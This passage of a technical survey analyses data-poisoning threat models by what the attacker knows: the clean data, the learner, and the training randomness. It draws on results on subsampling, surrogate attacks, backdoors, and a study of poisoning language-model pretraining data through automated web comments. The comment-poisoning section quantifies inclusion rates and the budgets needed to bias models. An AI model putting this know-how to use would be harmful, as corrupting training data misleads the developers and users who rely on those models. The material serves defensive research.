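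The theorem makes this gap as wide as one likes. For any budget k and any two probabilities p₁ < p₂, there is a feature-selection problem with normally distributed data on which the Lasso very probably finds the right features when nobody interferes, and

- every data-oblivious attacker wins with probability at most p₁;
- some data-aware attacker wins with probability at least p₂.

So p₁ could be 1% and p₂ 99%. However, the theorem only establishes that such problems exist. In the proof, the number of features, the dataset size and the amount of noise are chosen to suit k and the two probabilities, so the proof does not give the size of the gap on an existing dataset.

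Deng and colleagues showed attackers random portions of the clean data, from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points, and counted how many poisoned rows each needed. Every attacker added k identical rows with a 1 for the target feature, a 0 for all the others and an outcome of 1. The attackers differed only in how they chose the target. On artificial data with 300 rows and 500,000 features, the attacker who saw none of the data needed far more poisoned rows than the one who saw all of it.

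Partial knowledge helped the attacker surprisingly little on some real data. One dataset has 19,993 gene measurements for each of 187 smokers, with and without lung cancer, and another has 5,748 for each of 171 patients. An attacker who saw half of the rows in these datasets still could not identify the most unstable gene, and in some cases knowing 20% of a dataset was hardly better than knowing none of it. On images of handwritten digits, the number of poisoned rows fell faster as the attacker saw more. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the images being less noisy, so that part of the dataset looks more like the whole. A leak of a fifth of the data might therefore be almost harmless for one dataset and serious for another.

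Deng and colleagues also prove a separation for classification, but I would not put much weight on it as evidence about secrecy.

The data are points in a plane, and a line through the centre divides the two classes. A data-aware attacker that adds a share η of poisoned points can raise the error rate in proportion to η, while a data-oblivious attacker can raise it on average by at most an amount proportional to η². But the proof averages over all possible lines after the attacker has chosen its poisoned points, so the data-oblivious attacker does not know the distribution of the labelled points either. If it knew the line, it could raise the error rate about as much as the data-aware attacker, because the share of points near a given line is predictable in a large dataset.

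### Blind attackers

An attacker who does not know the distribution is near the bottom of the table. *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners* (Beatson, Wang and Liu, 2016) studies an attacker who has not seen the data and does not know the learning algorithm. The attacker knows only a family of distributions that includes the true one. Such an attacker need not be malicious, and could be someone who gives an online service false information to keep it from inferring their income or medical history.

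In their model, each item is genuine with probability α and otherwise comes from the attacker. The simplest attack spreads the false items evenly over all possible values. Beatson and colleagues prove that this cuts the effective size of a dataset of n items to at most

n · V · α² / (1 − α)

where V is the volume of the range of possible values. This holds for every learner, even one that knows exactly how the attacker made up its items. If V is 1 and 70% of 1,000 items are false, the 300 genuine items are worth only about 129.

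In a "mimic" attack, the attacker draws the false items from the same family of distributions as the real data. If the true average is 0.3, for instance, the false items might look like an honest sample with an average of −0.3. The attack does more harm when the learner does not know how the attacker generated the false items. In that case, the effective size of a dataset of n items, of which a fraction α are clean, is at most n(2α − 1)² / (1 − α), so 1,000 items with 40% false are equivalent to at most about 100 clean ones. Once half of the items are false, the learner cannot tell which average is the real one, however much data it collects.

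These budgets are very large. If only a quarter of the items are false, the mimic formula gives n, and the bound no longer shows any harm. Beatson and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may not be tight. The bounds also apply to the best possible learner, and a blind attacker may need a far smaller budget against an ordinary one. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes succeeded with 1% of the messages, using no knowledge of the victim's mail beyond its language.

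### Training on a random part of the data

A data-aware attacker has an advantage because it can tailor its edits to the exact dataset the learner will use. The learner can counter this by collecting more data than it needs and training on a random subset.

*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example of such tailoring. The data are flips of a fair coin, and an algorithm answers "yes" if the number of heads is an exact multiple of 100. An attacker who has to act before the flips can hardly change the chance of a "yes", but one who sees the flips can get a "yes" every time by turning over at most 50 coins. If the algorithm instead used a random half of the coins, the attacker could still make the total number of heads a multiple of 100, but could not control the number in that half because it could not predict which coins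 would be chosen.

Blanc, Lange and colleagues conjectured that this remedy works for every kind of edit, and proved it for attackers who only add items. Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, a paper that first appeared in 2024, prove it in general. Let A be any learner that takes n items. Let A′ be the learner that takes m items, picks n of them at random and runs A on those. Suppose that

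m = O( n⁴ (ln d)² / τ⁴ )

where O hides a constant factor, τ is a tolerance, and d is the number of different things into which the attacker can turn an item. Then a data-aware attacker can achieve almost exactly as much against A′ as a data-oblivious attacker can against A. More precisely, for any yes-or-no test of the finished model, the highest probability of a "yes" that each attacker can bring about differs by at most τ.

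The value of d depends on the permitted edits. It is 2 if the attacker can only delete items, since each item is either kept or deleted, or if it can only switch labels between spam and ham. If the attacker can replace an item with anything, d is the number of possible items. Both attackers have the same budget as a fraction of the data, so the data-aware attacker may edit more items in the larger dataset. The theorem also allows budgets that weight each edit differently. An attacker with a fixed budget of k items could edit a smaller fraction of the larger dataset.

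To prove the theorem, Blanc and Valiant show that, after subsampling, every data-aware attack looks almost like a random choice among data-oblivious attacks. A random choice can't do better than the best option available, so the data-aware attacker has almost no advantage left. The random choice is needed because a single data-oblivious attack can't always match a data-aware one. Suppose the attacker may change half of a set of coin flips, and it makes all the coins show whichever side is in the majority. Any two coins from the result will match, and they are equally likely to be two heads or two tails. A single data-oblivious attack can only change the odds of independent flips, so it can't produce this pattern, but a random choice between all heads and all tails can.

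The fourth power comes from combining two error bounds in the proof, which considers what happens when r of the poisoned items are revealed. Given those, another n items picked at random are nearly independent of each other, with an error of about n√(ln d / r), so r has to be about n² ln d / τ². But the revealed items also carry information about the clean data, and if they carry too much, no data-oblivious attacker could have produced the rest. The error from this is about n√(r ln d / m), so m has to be about n² r ln d / τ². Substituting for r makes m about n⁴ (ln d)² / τ⁴.

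For a learner that needs 1,000 items, with d = 2 and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁵ items before the constant, which is more mail than any office has. Blanc and Valiant still advise practitioners to try subsampling, and a much smaller surplus may be enough against a particular attack. The random choice must stay hidden, because an attacker who knew which n items the learner would pick could tailor its edits to them.

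### How much extra data the defender needs

Blanc and Valiant show that some increase is unavoidable with the example of estimating how many kinds of item exist when all kinds are equally common and the attacker may delete half of the data. With a million kinds, repeats begin to appear after roughly a thousand items, as in the birthday problem, and the learner can estimate the number of kinds from how soon they appear. A data-oblivious attacker cannot prevent this, because whichever kinds it removes, the others still repeat. A data-aware attacker can delete the repeats, so the learner needs on the order of a million items. In general, a task that takes n items against the data-oblivious attacker can take about n² against the data-aware one. For deletions, the worst-case increase is therefore between the square and the fourth power.

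In *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) found a gap between data-aware and data-oblivious attackers in a more natural problem. The learner has to decide whether normally distributed data are centred on zero or on a point at least a distance s away. When the number of dimensions p is very large, this takes about pη²/s⁴ items against a data-aware attacker with a budget of η, and about pη³/s⁴ against a data-oblivious one, ignoring logarithmic factors. At a budget of 1%, hiding the clean data from the attacker therefore reduces the number of items needed by a factor of about 100. The gap remains even if the attacker may only add items.

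If the learner has to estimate the centre instead of just testing whether it is zero, however, it needs about the same amount of data against either attacker. The test that benefits from secrecy is also too slow to run on large problems, and Canonne and colleagues give strong evidence that every fast test needs as much data against the data-oblivious attacker as against the data-aware one.

The required surplus can be infinite. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, construct a problem that a learner can solve if the attacker adds items without seeing the data, but cannot solve with any amount of data if the attacker sees it first. In a simplified version, someone draws words from an unknown list and occasionally gives the list's catalogue number instead. The learner has to identify the list, and one genuine catalogue number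 is enough. A data-aware attacker looks at the words drawn so far, finds a quite different list that also contains all of them, and adds its catalogue number. A data-oblivious attacker has to choose its false list in advance, and the words drawn will usually include some that are not on it.

The trick requires an unlimited supply of lists of unlimited length, so the number of possible items is infinite. Blanc and Valiant's bound grows with the logarithm of that number when the attacker can add anything, so it gives no guarantee here. Lechner and colleagues describe their problem as somewhat contrived. If a computer stores each item in a fixed number of bits, the number of possible items is finite.

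The Lasso result is also consistent with the equivalence theorem. Deng and colleagues fix both the dataset and the learner, a Lasso that trains on every item, whereas Blanc and Valiant let the defender change the learner and collect more data. Blanc, Lange and colleagues point out that the same Lasso would withstand the data-aware attacker if it trained on a random subsample of a large enough dataset. A gene that is unstable in the full dataset need not be unstable in the subsample, and the attacker can't tell which gene will be.

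Blanc and Valiant conclude that private data does not offer much more robustness than public data. That is fair if "much more" means more than a polynomial factor in the amount of data. But a hospital with 187 patients cannot collect data on 187² patients (about 35,000), let alone 187⁴. Of secrecy and more data, secrecy may be the only protection available to such a defender.

### Whether to assume that the attacker knows everything

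The best reason for Ma and colleagues' assumption is that any limit on the damage a data-aware attacker can do with k edits also applies to data-oblivious and blind attackers, who know less. A guarantee that relies on secrecy covers fewer attackers and fails if the data leaks. Deng and colleagues note that the protection from differential privacy does not depend on secrecy and holds even if the attacker chose the entire training set.

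Clean data is sometimes public. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* points out that the developers of open datasets for language models, such as DCLM and FineWeb, publish their exact sources and the tools they used to select the text. Deng and colleagues compare hidden training data to the secret randomness in cryptography, and they reject the charge of "security through obscurity" because their attacker knows the algorithm and the distribution. But training data can leak, and an office's mail archive, unlike a cryptographic key, is not easy to replace. Everyone who has written to the office also already knows part of the archive.

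Beatson and colleagues object that full knowledge of the clean data is often unrealistic. The attacker would need inside access or would have to estimate the distribution, which is the same problem the learner is trying to solve. A defender who assumes the attacker knows too much may give up accuracy to stop attacks that nobody could carry out. Deng and colleagues mention organisations that train a model jointly under a cryptographic protocol, so that each sees only its own records. The data-aware threat model does not fit a dishonest member of such a group.

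Assuming that the attacker knows all the clean data is better for proving that a defence works than for measuring how dangerous an attack is. Ma and colleagues report that altering the data for 100 of 1,598 wines was enough for their attack to succeed, but their attacker had seen the data for all of them. An attacker who had seen less might have needed to alter more.

### Poisoning pages that a crawler may never collect

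The attacker in the July 2026 computational propaganda study knows much less. It uses automated tools to post comments on public websites, and it neither knows nor controls which pages the developer will collect. It has no access to the training data, code or model, but it can run publicly released filtering tools on its comments before posting them.

The study estimates the chance that a comment reaches the training data by multiplying three probabilities:

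P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

To estimate the first, the study examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found comments on 3.4% of them. It then replaced existing comments in the stored copies with poisoned ones, and 71.9% of these survived the conversion to plain text. Only 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three percentages gives about 0.13%.

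Even a success rate of 0.13% could be enough for an attack, because comments are easy to post. The study cites a finding by Souly and colleagues (2025) that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. At that rate, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the data. It could need fewer attempts, since it can see which pages take comments. About 4% of attempts on those pages would succeed, so about 6,300 comments would be enough, provided that the crawler visits the pages.

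The channel an attacker uses matters as much as the number of attempts. The study also considered online advertisements, which let outsiders place text on other people's pages, but they were useless to the attacker because their text did not appear in the plain text that crawlers extract.

To test what the poison does once it is in the data, the study trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with comments that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. It then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to statements favouring the attacker's chosen company. The table gives the results for the largest model before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

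| Share of poisoned text | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Poison clearly changed the model before instruction tuning, even at one part in 100,000, but tuning on clean data removed most of the effect. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after tuning, and the two largest kept less than 15%. Poisoned comments without question-and-answer labels, which are the hardest to filter out, had no measurable effect on the largest model after tuning.

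These experiments put the poison directly into the training data, so they do not show that an outsider could reach the same levels. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and 0.001% of that is 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length used in the study. If 0.13% of attempts get into the data, the attacker would have to try about 8 million pages. The 250-document figure is for backdoors and does not apply to this kind of persuasion.

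The inclusion rate is uncertain because the study posted nothing on live websites, where spam protection might have blocked many comments, and tested only one set of filters, which a commercial developer might not use. The attacker's ignorance also changes what its budget means. Ma and colleagues' attacker chooses up to k edits, all of which take effect, whereas the commenter chooses only how many times to try. The number of edits that reach the dataset then depends on chance and on the developer's later decisions.

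## What the attacker knows of the learner

Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the learner M and the noise distribution ν. M stands for everything that turns a dataset into a finished model, so this is a lot to know. Their formula for output perturbation already includes a type of model with parameters θ, a loss ℓ, a penalty Ω with strength λ, and noise of a certain scale. The formula takes the items zᵢ as given, but somebody has to decide which features to extract from each email or patient record. The victim may also discard suspicious items before training, or retrain the finished model on trusted data to remove any backdoor. A real attacker is likely to know some of these parts and guess the others.

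An attack can fail because of one wrong guess about the learner. Suppose the rival bidder in the tender example knows exactly how the office's filter scores words, but not that the office deletes duplicate emails before retraining. If the bidder sends 20 identical junk emails, only one stays in the training data. "Tender" then occurs in 2 of 101 spam emails, and its score rises from 0.09 to about 0.17 instead of 0.64.

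Researchers disagree on whether a defence is part of the learner. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the training data, features, model and loss, but not the victim's defence, and call this limited knowledge. In a paper that did not consider defences, the same attacker would count as knowing everything.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, requires a cipher to remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works, so that only the key has to stay secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". Keys and designs both leak, but a key is easy to replace, whereas a new design may mean replacing equipment everywhere. A defence that relies on a secret method fails when the method leaks, and its owner may not notice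 the leak.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) applies the principle to poisoning. Its attacker knows which algorithm the victim uses and how it works, though the training data and the trained model may be harder to obtain. Carlini and colleagues, writing about adversarial examples, let the defender keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. The secret can be fresh random numbers whose distribution is public, but not a fixed random vector added to every output, because an attacker can find that vector by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

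By this standard, the noise in Ma and colleagues' model is a legitimate secret, because each training run draws new noise. A secret architecture or set of features is a much weaker one, because replacing it means redesigning the system and former employees still know it.

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes how a test attack that does not fit the learner can make the learner seem more robust than it is. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy had worked for only 0.025% of malicious files against one PDF malware detector. They suspected that the detector was robust because its classifier was nonlinear, but the strategy was better suited to linear classifiers. Biggio and others then built an attack for nonlinear classifiers, and Šrndić and Laskov used it to show that detectors like theirs were vulnerable.

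Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence, and call resistance to them an "absolute bare-minimum". Carnerero-Cano and colleagues study such an attacker to show that defences fail. An attacker who knows about a defence can do at least as well as one who does not, so the same defences should also fail against a better-informed attacker. A failed attack would have shown little about what that attacker could do. In some of their tests, the defended model even performed worse than an unprotected one.

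### The objection to an all-knowing attacker

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) argue in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* that tests which overestimate the attacker misrepresent the danger to real systems. A commercial malware detector's architecture may be public, but its maker trains it on private data and combines known features with undisclosed ones, such as reputation scores. Adding an undisclosed feature might mean that an outsider needs ten times as many poisoned items, while an attacker who knows the feature might need no more than before. If the maker tested the feature only against the second attacker, it would seem worthless, and the maker might drop it.

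Biggio and Roli treat results for an attacker with perfect knowledge as upper bounds on the damage. The expected damage can be far lower. They recommend testing a system under several assumptions about what the attacker knows. That seems right for estimating the risk to one system, but a guarantee should assume that the attacker knows the learner as well as the data.

### Recording partial knowledge

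Biggio and Roli describe the attacker's knowledge by four components:

(D, X, f, w)

D is the training data, X the set of features, f the learning algorithm with its loss, and w the trained parameters and other settings. A hat over a letter means that the attacker has only a substitute. An attacker with perfect knowledge has all four. An attacker with limited knowledge usually knows the features and often the algorithm, but has to collect similar data of its own, which gives (D̂, X, f, ŵ). If it does not know the algorithm either, it needs a surrogate learner, which gives (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ). An attacker with "zero knowledge" has only substitutes for all four, or (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ). Biggio and Roli point out that even this attacker knows something. If a classifier tells animals apart, its training data must have been pictures of animals.

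Suciu and colleagues' scheme, FAIL, is named for features, algorithm, instances and leverage. The first three describe what the attacker knows, where "instances" are the training items available to it. Leverage describes what the attacker can do, specifically which features it can change. When Suciu and colleagues poisoned a system that predicts data breaches, 63% of attacks succeeded in one scenario, but only 5% succeeded in another where the attacker could influence fewer features.

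NIST's 2025 taxonomy sorts attackers into three broad categories by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) notes that NIST's guidelines standardise the terminology but leave system owners to decide which risks to deal with first.

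A backdoor attack by Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, shows how the schemes differ. The attacker contaminates a public image set but knows nothing about the network the victim will train on it.

| Scheme | How it classifies this attacker |
|---|---|
| Biggio and Roli | Limited knowledge, with a surrogate learner |
| FAIL | Features: all pixels. Algorithm: unknown. Instances: the public dataset. Leverage: all pixels |
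| NIST | Grey-box |

The label in the first row is ambiguous. Biggio and Roli's formula for it puts a hat on D, meaning that the attacker has only a substitute for the training data. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) uses the same label for an attacker who has the real training data and lacks only the algorithm. The Lasso results show that this difference can determine whether an attack works. FAIL avoids the ambiguity by recording knowledge of the data separately.

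Biggio and Roli's components and the dimensions of FAIL have no separate entry for the defence or the noise distribution. Ma and colleagues' attacker is also hard to classify. It knows D, X and f, but it can't know the trained parameters w, because they depend on noise that the victim has not yet drawn. It therefore falls just short of perfect knowledge, even though it knows everything that can be known when it acts. A threat model is clearer if it lists each thing the attacker knows, even when it also gives that knowledge a label.

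### Attacks prepared on a stand-in

An attacker who does not know the learner can train a surrogate model, design the edits to work against it, and hope that they also work on the real learner. Researchers call this a surrogate attack, and say that it transfers if it succeeds on the real learner. Some attackers use a surrogate even when they know the learner, because the real one is too hard to optimise against. Ma and colleagues test attacks of this kind.

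Suciu and colleagues measured how much less successful an attacker is with an imperfect stand-in for the victim's model. Their poisoning attack tries to change how the model classifies one chosen item while leaving its other behaviour almost intact. One model they attacked was Drebin, an Android malware detector that uses 545,333 features, such as the permissions an app requests. The attacker wanted a particular malicious app to pass as harmless, and could supply at most 0.5% of the training set as poisoned apps. They ran 1,717 attacks under each condition. The attacker tried each attack on the stand-in first and launched only those that worked there.

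| What the attacker had | Worked on the stand-in | Worked on the real detector | Would have worked if it had launched them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A different training algorithm | 42% | 33% | 42% |
| Different settings | 38% | 35% | 48% |
| 60% of the features | 77% | 12% | 13% |
| 20% of the features | 79% | 3% | 5% |

The attacker with different settings lost 15 percentage points, mostly because it was too cautious. Its stand-in was more strongly regularised than the real detector. Regularisation limits the influence of individual items, so this probably made many attacks that would have worked look hopeless. If the attacker had launched every attack, 48% would have succeeded, almost as many as with full knowledge. Missing features instead made the attacker overconfident, and launching every attack would hardly have helped.

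If most of the features really are secret, the 50% figure greatly overstates the danger this detector's maker now faces. This supports Suciu and colleagues' objection. They call feature secrecy the most promising direction for defending linear classifiers, but note that an attacker may be able to find substitutes for features it can't see.

Hiding an image classifier's architecture from the attacker made little difference. The attack succeeded on 70% of 100 target images when the attacker had full knowledge, 65% when the attacker's substitute network had one layer fewer than the victim's, and 67% when its final layers had half as many neurons. With so few images, these differences could easily be due to chance. Even with full knowledge, the attack worked on 78% of targets in the attacker's copy of the network but 70% in the victim's, because the software did not process the training items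 in the same order each time.

Evasion attacks may transfer quite differently from poisoning attacks. Suciu and colleagues tested an evasion attack on handwritten digits with the same two kinds of stand-in, and its success rate fell from 80% to 10% with one and 20% with the other. The attack and the images were different, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason not to use evasion transfer rates to predict poisoning transfer rates.

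An attacker may need only a general idea of the victim's defence. Suciu and colleagues tested a filter called RONI ("reject on negative impact") on 97 successful attacks against the malware detector. RONI measures how much each suspicious item harms the model's performance and discards the worst. It caught none of the poisoned apps, because each app does little harm by itself. An attacker who knows that such filters exist can therefore plan for them without knowing the victim's exact version.

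### Some predictions are much easier to attack than others

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* assumes a white-box attacker who knows the clean data, the architecture and the training procedure. It does so because it aims to measure the strongest possible threat and because attacks through stand-ins "suffer a severe performance drop", for which it cites a 2021 benchmark by Schwarzschild and others. Suciu and colleagues' results suggest that the size of the drop depends on what the attacker lacks.

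Even attackers with full knowledge of the learner succeeded far more often on some targets than on others. The study tried to make a network classify each of 100 test images of planes as each of nine other things, such as a bird or a ship. It repeated each of these 900 attacks on eight networks with different random starting points, using poison in 1% of the training data. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked every time and 17.44% worked less than 40% of the time.

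The study predicts which images are hard to attack from how the network learns them on clean data. It trains the network M times from different starting points, with N passes through the data each time, and computes

EPA = (1/MN) Σₘ Σₙ 1[ f_(m,n)(x) = y ]

Here f_(m,n) is the network in run m after n passes, and the bracket is 1 if that network classifies image x correctly and 0 otherwise. Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is therefore the share of these snapshots that classify the image correctly. With 100 runs of 40 passes each, attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 plane images with the highest EPA and 93.83% of the time on the 50 with the lowest.

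These groups are the two extremes. Among 200 planes picked at random, the correlation between EPA and the same attack's success was only −0.14, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none. For a second attack, it was −0.51. On a dataset with 200 classes and only 500 images in each, EPA did not predict success consistently, which the study attributes to poorly trained networks.

The budget also matters. For images of dogs, poison in 1% of the data worked almost equally well on the two extremes, at 96% and 99%. At 0.1%, it worked 26% of the time on the hard images and 66% on the easy ones. A comparison of informed and uninformed attackers could therefore show a big difference at a small budget and almost none at a large budget.

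The study recommends judging attacks by their success on the hardest targets. This is a good way to compare attacks, but a defender should worry more about the easiest targets, because an attacker who is free to choose will pick those. Anyone who has the clean data and knows the learner can calculate EPA without carrying out an attack, so knowing the learner can also help an attacker choose a target.

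### Attackers who have only the data

Wang and colleagues tested their 2026 backdoor attack on four image datasets, poisoning 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the training data. Undefended models gave the attacker's label to between 97.8% and 100% of images with the trigger. BadNets, a much simpler attack from 2017, did nearly as well in the same tests, at 96.1% to 100%. It uses a fixed patch as its trigger and needs no stand-in model, so an attacker needs to know very little about the learner to plant a backdoor in an undefended model.

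Wang and colleagues' attack held up much better than BadNets when the victim retrained the finished model on a small set of clean images. After the strongest version of this defence, BadNets worked on at most 5.3% of images, and none of the other five attacks in the comparison exceeded 13.8%. Wang and colleagues' attack still worked on 31.5% to 100% of images, depending on the dataset and the budget.

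Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the victim's network. However, the attacker prepares the triggers with a stand-in, and on three of the four datasets the stand-in was of the same type as the victim's network. These results may therefore overstate how well an attacker with only the data would do. In a separate test, they used weaker stand-ins, the smallest with about a fifth as many parameters as the largest. The choice of stand-in made little difference without a defence, with success rates between 99.22% and 99.74%. After the victim retrained part of its network on clean images, the success rate was 78.68% with the best stand-in and 12.87% with the worst.

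Some defence papers assume the same kind of attacker. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who can change the training data in any way but knows nothing about the architecture or the loss. Their defence adds a simple side branch to the network, which tends to learn the backdoor, and removes the branch after training. In an appendix, they separately consider an attacker who knows about the defence. By Kerckhoffs's principle, that attacker belongs in the main test, because anyone who reads the paper knows about the side branch.

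## What the attacker does not know: the random draw made in training

In the model of Ma and colleagues, the attacker lacks only b, the random noise drawn in training. Hiding b makes a large difference against some learners but none against others, and the victim may fail to keep it hidden.

### Choosing before or after the draw

With hidden randomness, the attacker picks one poisoned dataset to minimise the expected attack cost J. The lowest value it can reach is

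J_hidden = min over D̃ in B(D, k) of E_b[ C( M(D̃, b) ) ]

With known randomness, it sees b first and can choose a different dataset for each value of b:

J_known = E_b[ min over D̃ in B(D, k) of C( M(D̃, b) ) ]

The formulas differ only in the order of the minimum and the average, and J_known is never higher than J_hidden. An attacker who sees b can always use the dataset it would have chosen without seeing b, which gives J_hidden on average, and switch only when another dataset gives a lower value for that b. J_known and J_hidden are equal if one dataset is the best choice for every b.

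For output perturbation, which adds b to the finished parameters, the difference can be large. Let θ̂(D̃) be the parameters before the noise, and suppose that the noise averages zero and that the attacker wants the model to land on θ′. Then

J(D̃) = ½ ‖θ̂(D̃) − θ′‖² + ½ E‖b‖²

An attacker who cannot see b can reduce only the first term. The second term remains even if the model is exactly at θ′ before the noise is added. An attacker who sees b can aim for θ′ − b, so that adding the noise moves the model to θ′. If its budget is large enough to reach θ′ − b for every b, the model always ends exactly at θ′.

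Gao and colleagues treat the attacker who sees the learner's random numbers, b, as the standard case and call an attacker who does not see them "weak". Ma and colleagues assume the weak attacker, and their bounds depend on that assumption. Differential privacy limits probabilities over the random draw of b, so it puts no limit on an attacker who already knows b.

### A learner that reports one bit

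A small example shows when seeing the noise helps the attacker. The dataset is a single bit whose clean value is 0. The attacker may change it and wants the learner to report a 1. The learner reports the bit truthfully with probability 3/4 and flips it otherwise.

- If the attacker leaves the bit alone, the report is 1 only when a flip occurs, so the attacker fails 75% of the time.
- If it cannot see the noise, its best choice is to change the bit to 1, and it fails 25% of the time.
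- If it can see whether a flip is coming, it changes the bit when there will be no flip and leaves it alone when there will be one. It never fails.

Another learner can produce the same probabilities by drawing a number r uniformly from 0 to 1. If the bit is 1, the learner reports 1 when r is at most 3/4, and if the bit is 0, it reports 1 when r is at most 1/4.

| Value of r | Probability | Report if the bit is 0 | Report if the bit is 1 |
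|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1/4 | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| Between 1/4 and 3/4 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Above 3/4 | 25% | 0 | 0 |

For every value of r, changing the bit to 1 is now at least as good as leaving it alone, so an attacker who sees r can do no better than one who doesn't. Both fail 25% of the time.

With the coin-flip learner, a draw that is bad for the attacker on one dataset is good for it on the other, so an attacker who sees the draw knows which dataset to use. With the threshold learner, a low r favours a report of 1 on both datasets. Running the two learners on a single dataset, however often, could not distinguish them, because both report 1 with the same probability. They also have the same level of differential privacy, ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1, so we can't tell from ε how much protection a learner would lose if its noise leaked.

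### Training on 50 emails out of 10,000

Gao and colleagues defend against an attacker with one known target input by training the learner on a small random subsample hidden from the attacker. The same technique makes data-aware attackers roughly equivalent to data-oblivious ones.

Suppose an office has 10,000 emails on file and the attacker may replace four of them. The learner picks 50 emails at random and ignores the rest. Each pick has a 4 in 10,000 chance of being a replaced email, so the chance that the 50 include any replaced emails is at most 50 × 4 / 10,000, or 2%. Otherwise, the learner trains on 50 clean emails and the attack has no effect.

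For a dataset of n items and a budget of k edits, Gao and colleagues use a subsample of √(n/k) items, which contains an edited item with probability at most √(k/n). A larger subsample would give a better model but would be more likely to contain an edited item. With four edits among the 10,000 emails, increasing the subsample from 50 emails to 1,000 raises the bound from 2% to 40%. If the office needs 1,000 emails to train a usable filter, the formula requires a dataset of one million emails per edit, or four million in this example.

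The method works well only if the budget grows more slowly than the dataset. If the attacker can always edit 1% of the data, the formula gives a subsample of ten emails, no matter how many the office collects.

An attacker who could see which 50 emails the learner would use would put all four edits among them, poisoning 8% of the training data. For this attacker, Gao and colleagues have a different learner, which trains several models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. The subsampling learner, which relies on hidden randomness, still has the advantage of returning the same kind of model as the original learner, such as a linear classifier. A vote among linear classifiers is usually not itself a linear classifier.

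### Learners that use no randomness

These results by Gao and colleagues assume that some rule available to the learner classifies everything correctly. Hanneke and colleagues showed that in this case a learner can achieve the best possible error rate, up to a constant factor, without randomness.

Often no rule is perfect, for instance because people disagree about whether a newsletter is spam. Let OPT be the lowest error rate that any available rule achieves. Hanneke and colleagues prove that for every deterministic learner there is a distribution of data on which an attacker can force an error rate of at least about 2·OPT. With n training items, the attacker needs about √n edits, up to logarithmic factors, so the share of items it must change shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows.

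Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 copies of one newsletter, and each recipient was equally likely to mark it as spam or ham. The learner predicts the majority label. The attacker's target is one more copy, whose label is equally random, so no rule can have an error rate below 50%. The attacker sees the target's label and may then relabel 100 copies, or 1% of the data. The number of spam labels has a standard deviation of 50, so it is usually within 100 of an even split. The attacker can therefore nearly always make the majority differ from the target's label, and the error rate is about 98%.

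Every deterministic learner has a weak spot like this. As the share of spam labels rises, its answer must switch from ham to spam at some point, and near that point an attacker can change the answer by altering a small share of the training items. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) describe Hanneke and colleagues as showing that the error can be driven close to 1. This agrees with 2·OPT when OPT is near one half, as it is here.

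Hanneke and colleagues left open whether randomness would help, but it does in the newsletter example. Suppose the learner picks 100 of the 10,000 labels at random and goes with the majority, tossing a coin if they tie. The attacker's 100 edits reduce the share of labels that match the target's from 50% to 49%. The chance that the learner's choice matches the target's label falls from 50% to about 42%, so the error rate is 58% instead of 98%.

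However, this learner relies on secrecy. An attacker who knew which 100 labels it was going to pick could change every one of them.

### Known randomness need not help the attacker

Chornomaz and colleagues prove that for every learner with some guarantee when its randomness is hidden from the attacker, another learner has the same guarantee even when the attacker knows the randomness (Theorem 2). The proof uses the same threshold trick as the one-bit example.

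Let p(D, x) be the probability that the original learner, trained on D, answers "spam" for input x. The converted learner draws r uniformly from 0 to 1 and answers "spam" if r ≤ p(D, x). It gives each answer with the same probability as the original learner, but the draws that produce "spam" are now the lowest ones on every dataset.

In the newsletter example, p is the share of all possible 100-label subsamples that have a spam majority, counting ties as half. If the target's label is spam, the attacker's edits reduce p from 50% to 42%. An attacker who sees r can change the answer only if r falls between 0.42 and 0.5. If r is lower, the answer is "spam" even after the edits, and if r is higher, it is "ham" even without them. The best strategy for every r is to relabel as many spam copies as possible, so seeing r doesn't help the attacker and the error rate is still 58%.

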